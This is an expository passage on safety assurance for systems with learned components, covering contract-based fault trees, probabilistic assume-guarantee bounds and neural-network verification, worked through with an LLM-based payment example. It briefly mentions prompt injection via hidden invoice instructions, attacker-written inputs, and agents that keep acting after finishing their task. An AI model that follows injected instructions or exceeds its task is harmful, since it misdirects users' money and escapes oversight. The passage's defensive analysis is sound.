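The ranking would change if the two processors were language models. Rushby's judgment about double faults applies to random faults in hardware with separate power supplies and locations. Yang's language-model judges often missed the same harmful actions, so the first case on the list is the main worry for such models. Coincidental agreement also becomes common if each model answers only "approve" or "reject", since very different inputs can lead to the same verdict. In the payment system, a scanning program that misreads 1,000 as 7,000 for every component acts as a distributor that sends the same wrong value to both models.

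### Fault trees from contracts

A failed assumption is a hazard, so a list of assumptions resembles the bottom level of a fault tree. *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, builds on this resemblance with a method that generates the tree automatically.

A fault tree can be built from components' contracts by giving each component two failure events. One occurs if the component breaks its guarantee although its assumption held, and the other if its surroundings break the assumption. For a component made of smaller ones, software searches for the minimal combinations of these events that allow the larger component's guarantee to fail. Each combination becomes an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the combinations. Repeating this at every level gives a tree with the same hierarchy as the design. Its basic events are the lowest-level components breaking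 their guarantees and the whole system's surroundings breaking its assumption.

The main example is an aircraft's wheel brakes, which have a normal, an alternate and an emergency system. The contract for the whole assumes that electrical and hydraulic power are available and that the two pedal signals agree, and guarantees that the brakes act when the pilot presses a pedal. The software found that braking is lost if all three systems violate their guarantees, or if the contract's assumptions fail and the emergency system violates its guarantee. In the second case, the normal and alternate systems can stop working without violating their contracts, because those contracts assume power. The emergency system's contract has no assumptions. The complete fault tree matched one in published aviation guidance almost event for event.

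The planner and the checker have a simpler fault tree. Their guarantee can fail if the planner sends something other than a number in euros, if the checker approves a correctly formatted amount that is over the cap, or if an invoice omits its currency. Each of these failures is a minimal cut set with one member. If the company's bank also enforces the cap, and its contract assumes nothing about the planner or the checker, then each cut set gains a second member, a failure at the bank.

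The hierarchy also saves computing time, because the software solves each level separately. Bozzano and colleagues compared their contract-based method with one that analyses the whole system at once. As they increased the number of possible faults in the brakes from 9 to 29, the number of minimal cut sets rose from 6 to 3,316. The whole-system method's computing time rose from about 3 seconds to 582, while the contract-based method took 1.8 seconds throughout.

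Bozzano and colleagues prove that the fault tree covers every combination of failures that can cause the top event, but it may also include some that cannot, because a component often does better than its contract requires. For example, if the normal brakes happened to work without power, the tree would still show a power loss as disabling them. This error is on the safe side, but a poorly written contract can make it large. In an earlier version of the brake contracts, each of two redundant control units had a single contract requiring it either to issue a braking command or to declare itself invalid. A unit that violated this contract could fail to brake without declaring itself invalid, so the tree wrongly showed each unit as able to cause the loss of braking alone. Splitting the contract into two, one for braking and one for the declaration, corrected this. The method also does not yet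 handle circular dependencies between failures.

Engineers can already use the approach in CHESS, an open-source design tool. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (Ihirwe, Mazzini and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool's safety analysis, which defines a component's failure as a failure to satisfy its contract. The older and more usual approach starts from a catalogue of faults. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool with a library of fault modes, such as an output that sticks at one value, becomes random or gradually declines. The analyst chooses which of these each component can have, and the software builds the fault tree from them. The 2015 paper lists contract-based trees as future work.

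Nobody has such a catalogue for language models, so contracts are most useful there. A planner may send a malformed amount because it misread the invoice, invented a figure or followed an instruction hidden in the document. In each case, the basic event is that the assumption held but the guarantee did not. As in the earlier payment tree, the engineer doesn't need a list of causes, but here the contract defines the failure exactly.

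The guarantee still has to be precise enough to check, and the tree's basic events are no more independent than those of a hand-drawn tree. A component also satisfies its contract only if every run satisfies it. If a planner sends one malformed amount in 10,000 proposals, it violates its contract, and a proof that relies on that contract no longer applies to the system.

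## Contracts that hold with a probability

A planner that sends one malformed amount in 10,000 proposals still keeps its contract in 99.99 per cent of runs, and engineers can use this weaker fact. A probabilistic contract is an assume-guarantee contract that holds with at least a stated probability. These contracts have their own combination rules.

### The union bound rule

Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p1 and another with probability at least p2. They fail with probabilities of at most 1 − p1 and 1 − p2. According to the union bound, the probability that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. Both contracts therefore hold with probability at least

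1 − (1 − p1) − (1 − p2) = p1 + p2 − 1.

When both contracts hold in a run, their composition also holds, so the limit applies to the combined contract too. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) proves the rule in this form. If a proof shows that the payment company's checker always keeps its contract, then p2 is 1, and the planner and checker keep the combined contract in at least 99.99 per cent of runs.

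For a longer list of contracts, the engineer subtracts the sum of the failure probabilities from 1. The table compares the result with the figure for independent failures.

| Number of contracts | Each holds with probability | All hold, without assuming independence | All hold, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | at least 0.95 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 0.999 | at least 0.90 | 0.905 |
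| 1,000 | 0.999 | at least 0 | 0.368 |

When failures are rare and few, assuming independence gains almost nothing. With two redundant checkers, by contrast, the same assumption reduced the payment company's estimated risk from about 10 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The difficulty here comes from the number of contracts. If an agent takes 100 steps per task and its owner wants at most one failure in 10,000 tasks, the rule requires each step to fail at most once in a million attempts.

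The rule also doesn't account for backups, because it calculates a minimum probability that every part works. If two checkers each catch a wrong payment with probability 0.9, the rule shows only that both catch it with probability at least 0.8. The company needs only one of them to catch it, and to calculate how much the second checker helps, it has to use the limits on coinciding failures.

A contract can also hold with high probability even though its assumption sometimes fails, because runs in which the assumption fails count as satisfying the contract. The combined contract assumes that every invoice states its currency. If 5 invoices in 1,000 do not, the figure of 99.99 per cent gives no assurance about those five. To claim that no payment over the cap passes, whatever the invoices contain, the company must also subtract the 0.5 per cent of invoices that break the assumption, which leaves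 0.9999 + 0.995 − 1, or 99.49 per cent.

### The inputs behind each probability

The derivation adds up failure probabilities for the same run of the same system. Each must therefore be the probability that a component fails on the inputs it receives inside that system, and those inputs depend partly on the other components.

Suppose a model reads printed invoices perfectly but misreads a fifth of handwritten ones. On a test set in which 5 per cent of invoices are handwritten, it is right 99 per cent of the time. The company then installs a conventional program that processes most printed invoices itself and passes the rest, half of which are handwritten, to the model. The unchanged model is now right only 90 per cent of the time. If the company combined the old figure of 99 per cent with another component's 99 per cent, it would claim that both work in at least 98 per cent of runs. The true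 figure would be between 89 and 90 per cent.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) makes the input distribution part of the contract. The customer gives the supplier a probability distribution for some of the inputs, and the supplier states how often the component will meet its guarantee under that distribution. Inputs with no stated distribution can take any value, and a run counts as a success only if the guarantee holds for all those values.

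Their composition rule multiplies the two probabilities, so two components with guarantees of 0.99 give a combined guarantee of 0.9801. This is slightly better than the 0.98 from the union bound, but it requires the components' random inputs to be separate and independent. Delahaye and Caillaud leave composition undefined if one component's random input is another component's output. To connect such a pair, an engineer has to stop treating that input as random, and the receiving component must then meet its guarantee for every value the other component might send. This restriction applies when a language model's output is the input to another component.

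The same report does not cover availability, the share of time that a component works properly. A combined system needs both components to work at once, and their separate availabilities do not determine how often that happens. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) later also covered availability, and showed how to check probabilistic contracts by turning the task into standard verification problems.

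A proof that covers every possible input remains valid however the inputs change. Where no such proof exists, testers can measure the component inside the assembled system. They can also bound how much a change in inputs raises the failure rate. If no input is more than k times as common in the system as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. In the invoice example, handwritten invoices became ten times as common, so the model's failure rate of 1 per cent could rise to at most 10 per cent, which is what happened. It is hard to see how anyone could establish a useful k for free text, especially if an attacker can choose the text.

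### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Vin and colleagues' tool, ScenicProver, applies these rules to machines such as cars and drones that have learned components. Developers describe the machine's surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for generating random scenes, and write a contract for each component. They can support a contract with tests, a proof or an assumption.

To test a contract, the tool simulates a fixed number of independently drawn scenes and counts the runs in which the contract holds. A standard statistical method then gives a lower limit on the true probability that it holds, with a stated confidence. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the method has at most a one in 1,000 chance of setting the limit too high.

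A proof gives a probability of 1. Developers write it in Lean, a program that checks every step. For an assumption, developers simply enter a probability and a confidence, for instance because a manufacturer has promised a certain accuracy.

When ScenicProver composes two contracts, it adds their probabilities and subtracts 1, as in the union bound rule. It does the same when two contracts describe the same component and both must hold. If one contract refines another, the first contract's probability carries over unchanged to the second. The tool multiplies the confidences, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined result at 99.8 per cent.

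Multiplying the confidences requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, so if a test happens to make one component look better than it is, that must not make the same error more likely for another component. The component failures themselves don't have to be independent. Developers could easily break the requirement on evidence, because Vin and colleagues allow one set of simulations to support several contracts.

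The independence condition is almost unnecessary. The union bound applies to confidences as well, so two claims that each have confidence 0.999 have a joint confidence of at least 0.999 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.998 without it. Assuming independence raises this only to 0.998001. An unsupported assumption is a bigger worry, because the stated confidence accounts only for sampling error in testing and offers no protection if a manufacturer's promise is false.

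The tool's new rule, the weak merge, is for a component that developers understand well in some conditions and poorly in others. Suppose a proof covers 40 per cent of scenes, and tests show that the component succeeds in at least 95 per cent of the remaining scenes. The overall probability is then at least

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97.

This is a weighted average, with no subtraction, because each scene belongs to only one of the two groups. In general, the merged contract ensures only that at least one of the two original guarantees holds. If both contracts have the same guarantee, as they do in the two case studies, the merged contract has it too.

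Developers often do not know exactly what share of scenes a proof covers. ScenicProver therefore draws scenes from the full range and checks at the start of each whether the proved contract applies. If the contract applies, ScenicProver counts the scene as a success without simulating it, which leaves more computing time for the other scenes.

### Results for a car and a drone

The first case study is an automatic braking system that must keep a car from getting too close to the one ahead. It estimates the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate too. Vin and colleagues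 proved this in Lean, taking the manufacturers' guarantees as given. Both guarantees apply in about 35 per cent of scenes.

Vin and colleagues also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and assumed that in 99 per cent of runs the brakes then slow the car as specified. After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver guaranteed a safe distance in at least 94.59 per cent of runs. The comparison method, which tested the perception system in all conditions, reached 91.55 per cent in the same time and at the same confidence level. They report that 15 minutes with their method gave a better result than eight hours with the other.

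The study describes its baseline as testing the system as a monolith, or single unit, but the baseline was also a composition. Testing alone gave a figure of 92.55 per cent for the perception system, and combining this with the assumed 99 per cent for the brakes lowered it by one percentage point. ScenicProver's result fell by a point in the same way. The study therefore does not show how either result compares with testing the whole car.

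The test counts also cast doubt on ScenicProver's advantage. In the comparison method's tests, which covered all scenes, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1 per cent. In ScenicProver's tests, which covered only the difficult 65 per cent of scenes, it failed in 197 of 3,643, or 5.4 per cent. If perception never fails in the other 35 per cent, it should fail in only about 3.5 per cent of runs across all scenes. At that rate, the comparison method would have reached roughly 94.4 per cent, and ScenicProver's advantage would almost disappear. Perhaps the simulated sensors did not always meet the guarantees the proof depends on, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

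The drone study is a cleaner comparison because its baseline was a test of the whole drone. The drone must fly along a wall in wind, staying at least a metre from the wall and the floor but moving closer to either one when it is too far away. It combines satellite positioning, which is accurate when reception is good, with a camera-based method that is accurate in light wind. Vin and colleagues proved that the drone meets its contract when conditions suit the motors and both sensors, again assuming the accuracy of these parts. Those conditions held in 53 per cent of scenes.

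After eight hours, the compositional method guaranteed success in at least 99.81 per cent of runs, compared with 99.61 per cent for whole-system testing, both at 99.9 per cent confidence. The drone never failed in either set of tests, so the difference comes entirely from the number of scenes. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence is about 6.9/n. Whole-system testing completed 1,752 simulations and the compositional method completed 1,738, but under the compositional method another 1,980 scenes counted as successes because the proof covered them.

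The proof therefore roughly halved the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent. To reduce it tenfold in the same way, developers would need a proof covering about 90 per cent of scenes. The remaining scenes are likely to be those where learned components are hardest to understand.

AI may reduce the time needed to write proofs. Writing the braking proofs by hand took significant time, but the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by the agent cannot produce a false result. Neither study closes the gap between simulation and reality, which Vin and colleagues leave to future work.

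They also hope that developers who change one component will only have to retest that component. This works for contracts that have been proved, but not automatically for contracts that rest on tests. Their rule requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs, and that distribution depends on the whole system. For example, a new controller changes how closely the car follows the one ahead, and therefore the distances that the perception system has to measure. The old perception tests used the distances produced by the old controller, so their results may not hold with the new one.

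### Three layers for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose probabilistic contracts for agents built on language models. Their example is a care-home robot. A caregiver asks it to visit three residents before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model turns the request into a plan, which then has to pass three layers of checks:

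- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, the home's rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot has approval to act. It would block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It would stop the robot if a resident stepped into its path, and limit the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

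Each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. For example, the user layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms, and the operational layer assumes this.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. A procedure may start in one of the rooms after the written plan has been checked, and somebody may step in front of the robot after it has started moving. They conclude that any design with fewer layers either leaves some kind of safety unchecked or implicitly contains all three.

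The timing argument is convincing, but the minimum depends on a stronger requirement that the system check intent before the robot observes anything. Bensalem and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that physical actions are often irreversible, but that only supports checking intent before the robot acts. The robot still has all its earlier information after observing, so a single check just before it moves could cover both the plan and the surroundings.

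They reply that such a check would really be two layers with a hidden boundary, which would make it harder to audit. This may be good engineering advice, but it makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because any successful design with fewer layers can be counted as three layers with hidden boundaries. The functional layer also matters much less for some agents than for a robot. The payment company's system, for example, has no movement left to control once it has sent an instruction to the bank.

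### Bounds for the three layers

Bensalem and colleagues define the system as safe if its user, operational and functional guarantees all hold. Let pU, pO and pF be the respective probabilities that these guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas for the probability of safety, B1 to B4, and illustrate them with values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

B1 is the union bound rule for three contracts, pU + pO + pF − 2, which gives at least 0.77. B4 is a product of conditional probabilities:

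P(safe) = pU × pO|U × pF|OU.

Here pO|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and pF|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both of the others do. The formula is exact and does not require independence. It also meets the condition about inputs, because each conditional probability covers only runs in which the earlier guarantees held. With illustrative values of 0.94 and 0.96 for the conditional probabilities, the result is 0.857. Multiplying the three original probabilities as if the guarantees were independent gives 0.787.

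To measure pO|U, testers have to know in which runs the user guarantee held. The user layer sometimes approves a bad plan, so they need a more reliable way to judge plans than its approval, at least for the test runs.

B2 is meant to improve on B1 by using the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. It adds all three of these rates to B1:

P(safe) ≥ pU + pO + pF − 2 + (sum of the three pairwise rates).

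This is not a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers always fail together, with probability 0.1. Each guarantee then holds with probability 0.9, so B1 gives 0.7. Each pair also fails together with probability 0.1, so B2 gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. But the true probability of safety is 0.9.

The mistake comes from miscounting triple failures. The exact formula, B3, adds the three pairwise rates to B1 and then subtracts the probability that all three layers fail together. B2 leaves out the subtraction, so it is an upper bound on the true probability. The appendix repeats the claim that B2 is a lower bound, although in its worked example B2 is 0.830 and the exact B3 is 0.826.

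A small change makes the formula valid. All three layers cannot fail together more often than any two of them do, so the engineer can subtract the smallest pairwise rate in place of the unknown triple rate:

P(safe) ≥ pU + pO + pF − 2 + (sum of the three pairwise rates) − (smallest pairwise rate).

If the layers always fail together, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is the exact value. In the robot example, where each pairwise rate is 0.02, it gives 0.81, which is tighter than B1's 0.77 and still below the exact value of 0.826.

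The worked example contains another inconsistency. B3 and B4 are both exact formulas for the same probability, but they give 0.826 and 0.857 because their inputs do not match. If pO|U is 0.94, the user and operational layers must fail together in 4.3 per cent of runs. B3 uses 2 per cent, which would make pO|U about 0.916. These numbers are only illustrations and the mismatch does not affect B4 itself, but an engineer who estimates the conditional and pairwise rates separately needs to check that they agree.

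Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a higher rate of joint failure raises both B2 and the true risk, but the true risk falls if the layers' separate failure rates stay fixed, as it does when a payment is blocked only if two checkers both act. Elsewhere they correctly note that positive dependence makes a calculation that assumes independence too pessimistic.

### Obstacles to using the bounds

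Bensalem and colleagues do not think any of the four formulas is ready to be used to certify a real agent. The main obstacle is estimating the probabilities. Standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on what came before, so 100 steps from one task are not 100 independent trials. Methods for dependent data exist, but nobody has adapted them to layers of this kind.

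Dependence between steps is less of a problem if testers count a complete task as one trial, as ScenicProver does with a complete simulation. The trials can then be independent if the agent starts each task with an empty memory and the testers draw the tasks at random. However, a task of 100 steps then provides only one data point. This approach does not suit an agent that carries its memory from task to task, because an early mistake can affect many later trials.

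Errors in the estimates also add up. If testers know each of the three probabilities only to within two percentage points, B1 could be off by six points. In the robot example, an error of four points in pO|U changes the result of B4 by almost four points. Testers have to measure every probability again whenever the language model changes.

Even if a model stays the same, the conditions its contract assumes can change. Under an ordinary contract, a slight violation of the assumption cancels the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer robust contracts, in which a small violation weakens the guarantee proportionally. This works for quantities such as speed or distance, where engineers can measure the size of a violation, but nobody has a suitable measure for plans in ordinary language. Counting the words that differ would not work, because "Pay the supplier" and "Don't pay the supplier"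 differ by one word, while two instructions with no words in common can mean the same thing.

The three layers also cover only one agent working for one person. The user layer can confirm that a caregiver had the authority to make a request, but it does not check messages from other agents, which can mislead the robot without containing any openly harmful instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that would trace every incoming instruction back to an authorised human, but they have not yet worked out its contract. The bounds would also have to account for failures that several agents share.

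## Learned components whose failure modes cannot be listed

Probabilities of failure can be combined only once the failures have been identified, so a safety analysis usually begins by listing the ways each component can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak. In safety-critical electronics, according to *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), engineers modelled each component's failure modes, which came mainly from random hardware failures and design faults, and then traced how each fault could spread through the system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can specify failure modes in advance, and that this assumption does not hold for the most capable AI systems.

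### Why a language model is not like a valve

A valve responds to a few quantities with known ranges, such as pressure and temperature, but a language model accepts any text. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten fragments long, and an invoice is much longer. Nobody knows how to sort these inputs into a manageable number of groups so that the model always behaves similarly within each group.

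Giving the model a narrow job makes it easier to list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that analysts can foresee the hazards of a system with a specific function, often by asking what a careless or malicious person could do in the same role. They think Microsoft should have foreseen that users would train its Twitter chatbot, Tay, to post racist messages, which happened in less than a day. For a general-purpose model, an analyst would have to consider every function and every environment. The payment company uses its model for a narrow job, so it knows that the hazard is misdirected money, but it still doesn't know which invoices will cause the model to choose the wrong payee.

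A language model's errors can also look exactly like correct output, whereas a leaking valve loses pressure and somebody notices. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper, which can add phrases that nobody spoke. In medical record keeping, this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs that looks as plausible as a correct one. Engineers learn about failure modes largely from failures they have seen, so their lists of failure modes omit errors that go unnoticed.

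A list of a valve's failure modes remains useful as long as the manufacturer keeps making the same valve, but a supplier can replace a language model overnight, and the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly.

### The risk outside the fault tree

If every combination of failures in a fault tree really does cause the harm, the true risk has two parts:

P(harm) = P(a listed combination occurs) + P(harm occurs without any listed combination).

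A fault tree gives the first part. It sets no useful limit on the second, which could be anything from zero to nearly 1.

For the payment system, the tree gave a risk of 1.1 in 10,000. Suppose the testers never tried a certain invoice layout, and in 1 of 1,000 runs a wrong payment gets past both checkers because of it. The true risk is then about 11 in 10,000, ten times the tree's figure, even though every number in the tree was correct for the invoices the testers used. Measuring the miss rates for those invoices more precisely would only refine the 1.1. The unlisted cause raises the risk so much because it acts as a minimal cut set with one member, bypassing the redundancy that made the calculated risk low.

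### A catalogue of agent faults

One response is to collect as many failures as possible and sort them. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects related to AI agents. They examined a sample of 385 faults by hand and sorted them into 34 types.

Most of the faults were in the conventional software around the model. The largest category, with 72 faults, covered problems such as missing or incompatible software packages. Another 59 came from code that misinterpreted its input. One tool, for example, could not download projects with Cyrillic file names. Only 48 concerned the connection to the language model, and many of those were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a miscounted text length.

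This pattern partly reflects how Shah and colleagues chose the faults. They kept only reports with evidence that developers had resolved the problem, so somebody had noticed every fault in the sample. If an agent misreads a contract and nobody notices, there is no bug report to include.

They also asked 145 developers whether the list matched their experience, and 122 said it broadly did. One of the others described many failures as "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong", and suggested separating these from formatting errors. Other developers mentioned agents that keep calling a service after finishing their task, and workflows that get stuck waiting for human approval. Shah and colleagues write that the survey's support for the list "does not establish completeness".

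The sample is also too small to reveal rare types. A sample of 385 reports is enough to estimate common proportions to within five percentage points, but a type that makes up one in 1,000 reports would have a 68 per cent chance of not appearing in it. The breakdown of the sample seems incomplete too, since its four main groups add up to only 370.

The catalogue is still a good source of test cases. Of the 28 installation failures, 26 came from changes in other software packages, so a company could reasonably test for those first. But an analyst cannot use the catalogue to get probabilities for a fault tree, because it gives only each type's share of the reported faults, and nobody recorded how many times the agents ran without a fault.

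### Counting contract violations

An engineer can avoid listing causes by treating any violation of a component's contract as a single basic event and measuring how often it happens. If the payment company's planner breaks its contract in 12 of 4,000 test runs, the measured rate is 0.3 per cent. That rate includes failures nobody has named or understood. If n runs produce no violations, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the rate.

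This is probably the best general answer to the listing problem, but it requires a contract that covers the harm and testers can check. The planner's existing contract is easy to check, but a wrong amount in euros still satisfies it. The contract "Every amount is what the company owes" would cover the harm, but somebody would have to read the invoice and perhaps the original order to check it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that learned components will often have no specification.

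The test inputs also have to resemble those the component will receive in use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the usual benchmarking of AI systems is not statistically valid testing, although they think valid testing could be enough where only modest confidence is needed. The measured failure rate accounts for unknown causes of failure only if those causes turn up in testing about as often as in use. Instead of listing every failure mode, the engineer has to sample every kind of input that matters, and the sample is unlikely to include an invoice that an attacker wrote to deceive the model.

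### Replacing a network with a table of errors

A single violation rate does not distinguish a small error from a dangerous one. When a network estimates a physical quantity, engineers can record its errors and calculate their effect on the whole system.

In 2023, researchers did this for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for the self-steering aircraft described earlier. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and the network with tables of error probabilities, which they calculated from 11,108 images. The table for the aircraft's heading has three rows:

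| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws estimates from the rows for the aircraft's true position and heading. The controller reacts to those estimates, and the aircraft moves. Software then calculates the probability that, within a given number of steps, the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the tables depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so the method works even for very large networks. It also doesn't require knowing why the network makes its errors.

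The zero in the table shows how a model can still omit a failure mode. The network never estimated "right" in the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of this error could still be about 0.14 per cent, but the model assigns the error a probability of zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the system's risk, but ignored any error that had not appeared in the data.

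The model also assumes that the network's errors on successive images are independent. In tests, a guard designed to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong rejected 17.9 per cent of the images, and the network's accuracy on headings rose from 70 to 76 per cent for the rest. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. If the rejections are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6 per cent. But if the guard rejects an image because of fog, the next one will probably be foggy too.

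### Assuming the worst

Engineers can also do without error probabilities by assuming that the network could give any estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues started this way when they calculated the weakest assumptions for the same taxiway system. They found no errors when perception was perfect, so any danger in their model came from wrong estimates.

A worst-case analysis remains valid when the light or the weather changes, because it already allows for every possible estimate. It also identifies which errors matter. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a talk by Pasareanu, gives an example in which the aircraft is well to one side of the centre line and pointing further outwards. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is centred, or that it is pointing straight ahead, the error can be tolerated, but both errors at once cannot.

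However, the analysis does not show how often the network makes a dangerous error. A monitor can stop the aircraft when this happens, but if the network is inaccurate, the aircraft will keep stopping. Pasareanu lists assumptions for language models as a question for future work. For the payment company, a worst-case analysis would have to assume the planner could propose any payment, so all the protection would have to come from the other components.

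*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses test data to set separate error ranges for different states of the system. Each range will contain the network's error with high probability. Software then works out every state the system could reach if the errors stay within those ranges. This is less pessimistic than assuming the network could produce any estimate, but the ranges are only as reliable as the test data.

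### Separate figures for separate situations

The TaxiNet tables combined images taken in very different light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) separated the bright images from the dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. Watson and colleagues calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps each, given at least a 90 per cent chance that it started centred and straight. The result was 3 per cent in bright light and 55 per cent in the dark. A single table for both gave 31 per cent, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. They caution that their model is highly simplified, so the comparison is more informative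 than the figures.

They also found a rule for combining stretches when the order of light and dark is unknown. Suppose an aircraft that starts a stretch in any acceptable condition fails with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends the stretch in an acceptable condition. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This is a compositional guarantee, and it does not require the stretches to be independent. For TaxiNet, however, ε was 0.306, so the upper bound is 52 per cent after two stretches and 84 per cent after five.

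In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) turn the same idea into a contract for a single component, with a separate guarantee for each situation. They applied it to a network that detects people and objects in driving images. The table shows some of their results for detecting people.

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
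| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The estimates add one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the observed counts, so the figure for fog is 6/24 instead of 5/22. This hardly affects large samples but prevents extreme conclusions from small ones. For example, the test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The method gives a detection rate of one in three, with high stated uncertainty, while a simple count would give zero.

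The overall failure rate is again an average, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the cars move to a foggier region, only these frequencies need to change. The overall figure of 65.3 per cent cannot be adjusted this way.

Herd and colleagues left the composition of several components for future work. Separate figures could be useful there because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, inputs that are hard for every component make failures coincide. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of people in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and a tenth of all cases are in fog. Each then misses 5.9 per cent overall, and multiplying the overall rates would give a joint miss rate of 0.35 per cent. If the detectors fail independently within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

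0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 per cent, about seven times as high. But somebody would still have to show that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Herd and colleagues note that failures may cluster in conditions their situations do not separate, such as dark clothing at night. Two detectors could easily share that weakness.

More detailed situations would help, but their number grows quickly. Ten features with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, most with little or no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall guarantee assumes a complete list of situations and does not cover any that nobody thought of. The approach therefore replaces a list of the component's failure modes with a list of the situations it could face. This may be an improvement for a car, since drivers know a good deal about weather and light, but it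 is much less clear what the equivalent list would be for the text of an invoice.

### Proving properties of the network

A proof about the network would cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tested. A typical verification tool might start with all the images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount in each pixel. It calculates the range of values each unit in the first layer can take, uses these ranges to find the ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. If every output in the final range is acceptable, the network is safe for all those images.

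The calculated ranges tend to be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. Tools can reduce this error by tracking how values are related or splitting the inputs into smaller sets, but both take more computing time. Another method limits how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The limits multiply, so if each of 24 layers can at most double a difference, the limit for the whole network is a factor of almost 17 million. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such strict limits would prevent a language model from focusing sharply on particular parts of a text, which some tasks require.

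Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes scalability and speed as the main points of comparison. Watson and colleagues (2025) write that such verification generally works only for networks of modest size. Applying it directly to large general-purpose models still raises severe problems of scale and specification, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026).

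Faster tools would not solve the specification problem. To prove that TaxiNet never mistakes left for right, an engineer would first have to define the set of all images that show an aircraft heading left, and no simple formula does this. Small changes to the pixels of one image are easy to define, but *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that such changes do not capture the structure of many real-world effects. The paper's method describes geometric changes in the image, so a proof can cover uncertainty about what the camera sees. For text, even the statement to be proved may be unclear. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a study of AI-generated hardware designs, notes that a description in ordinary language can have several valid formal translations.

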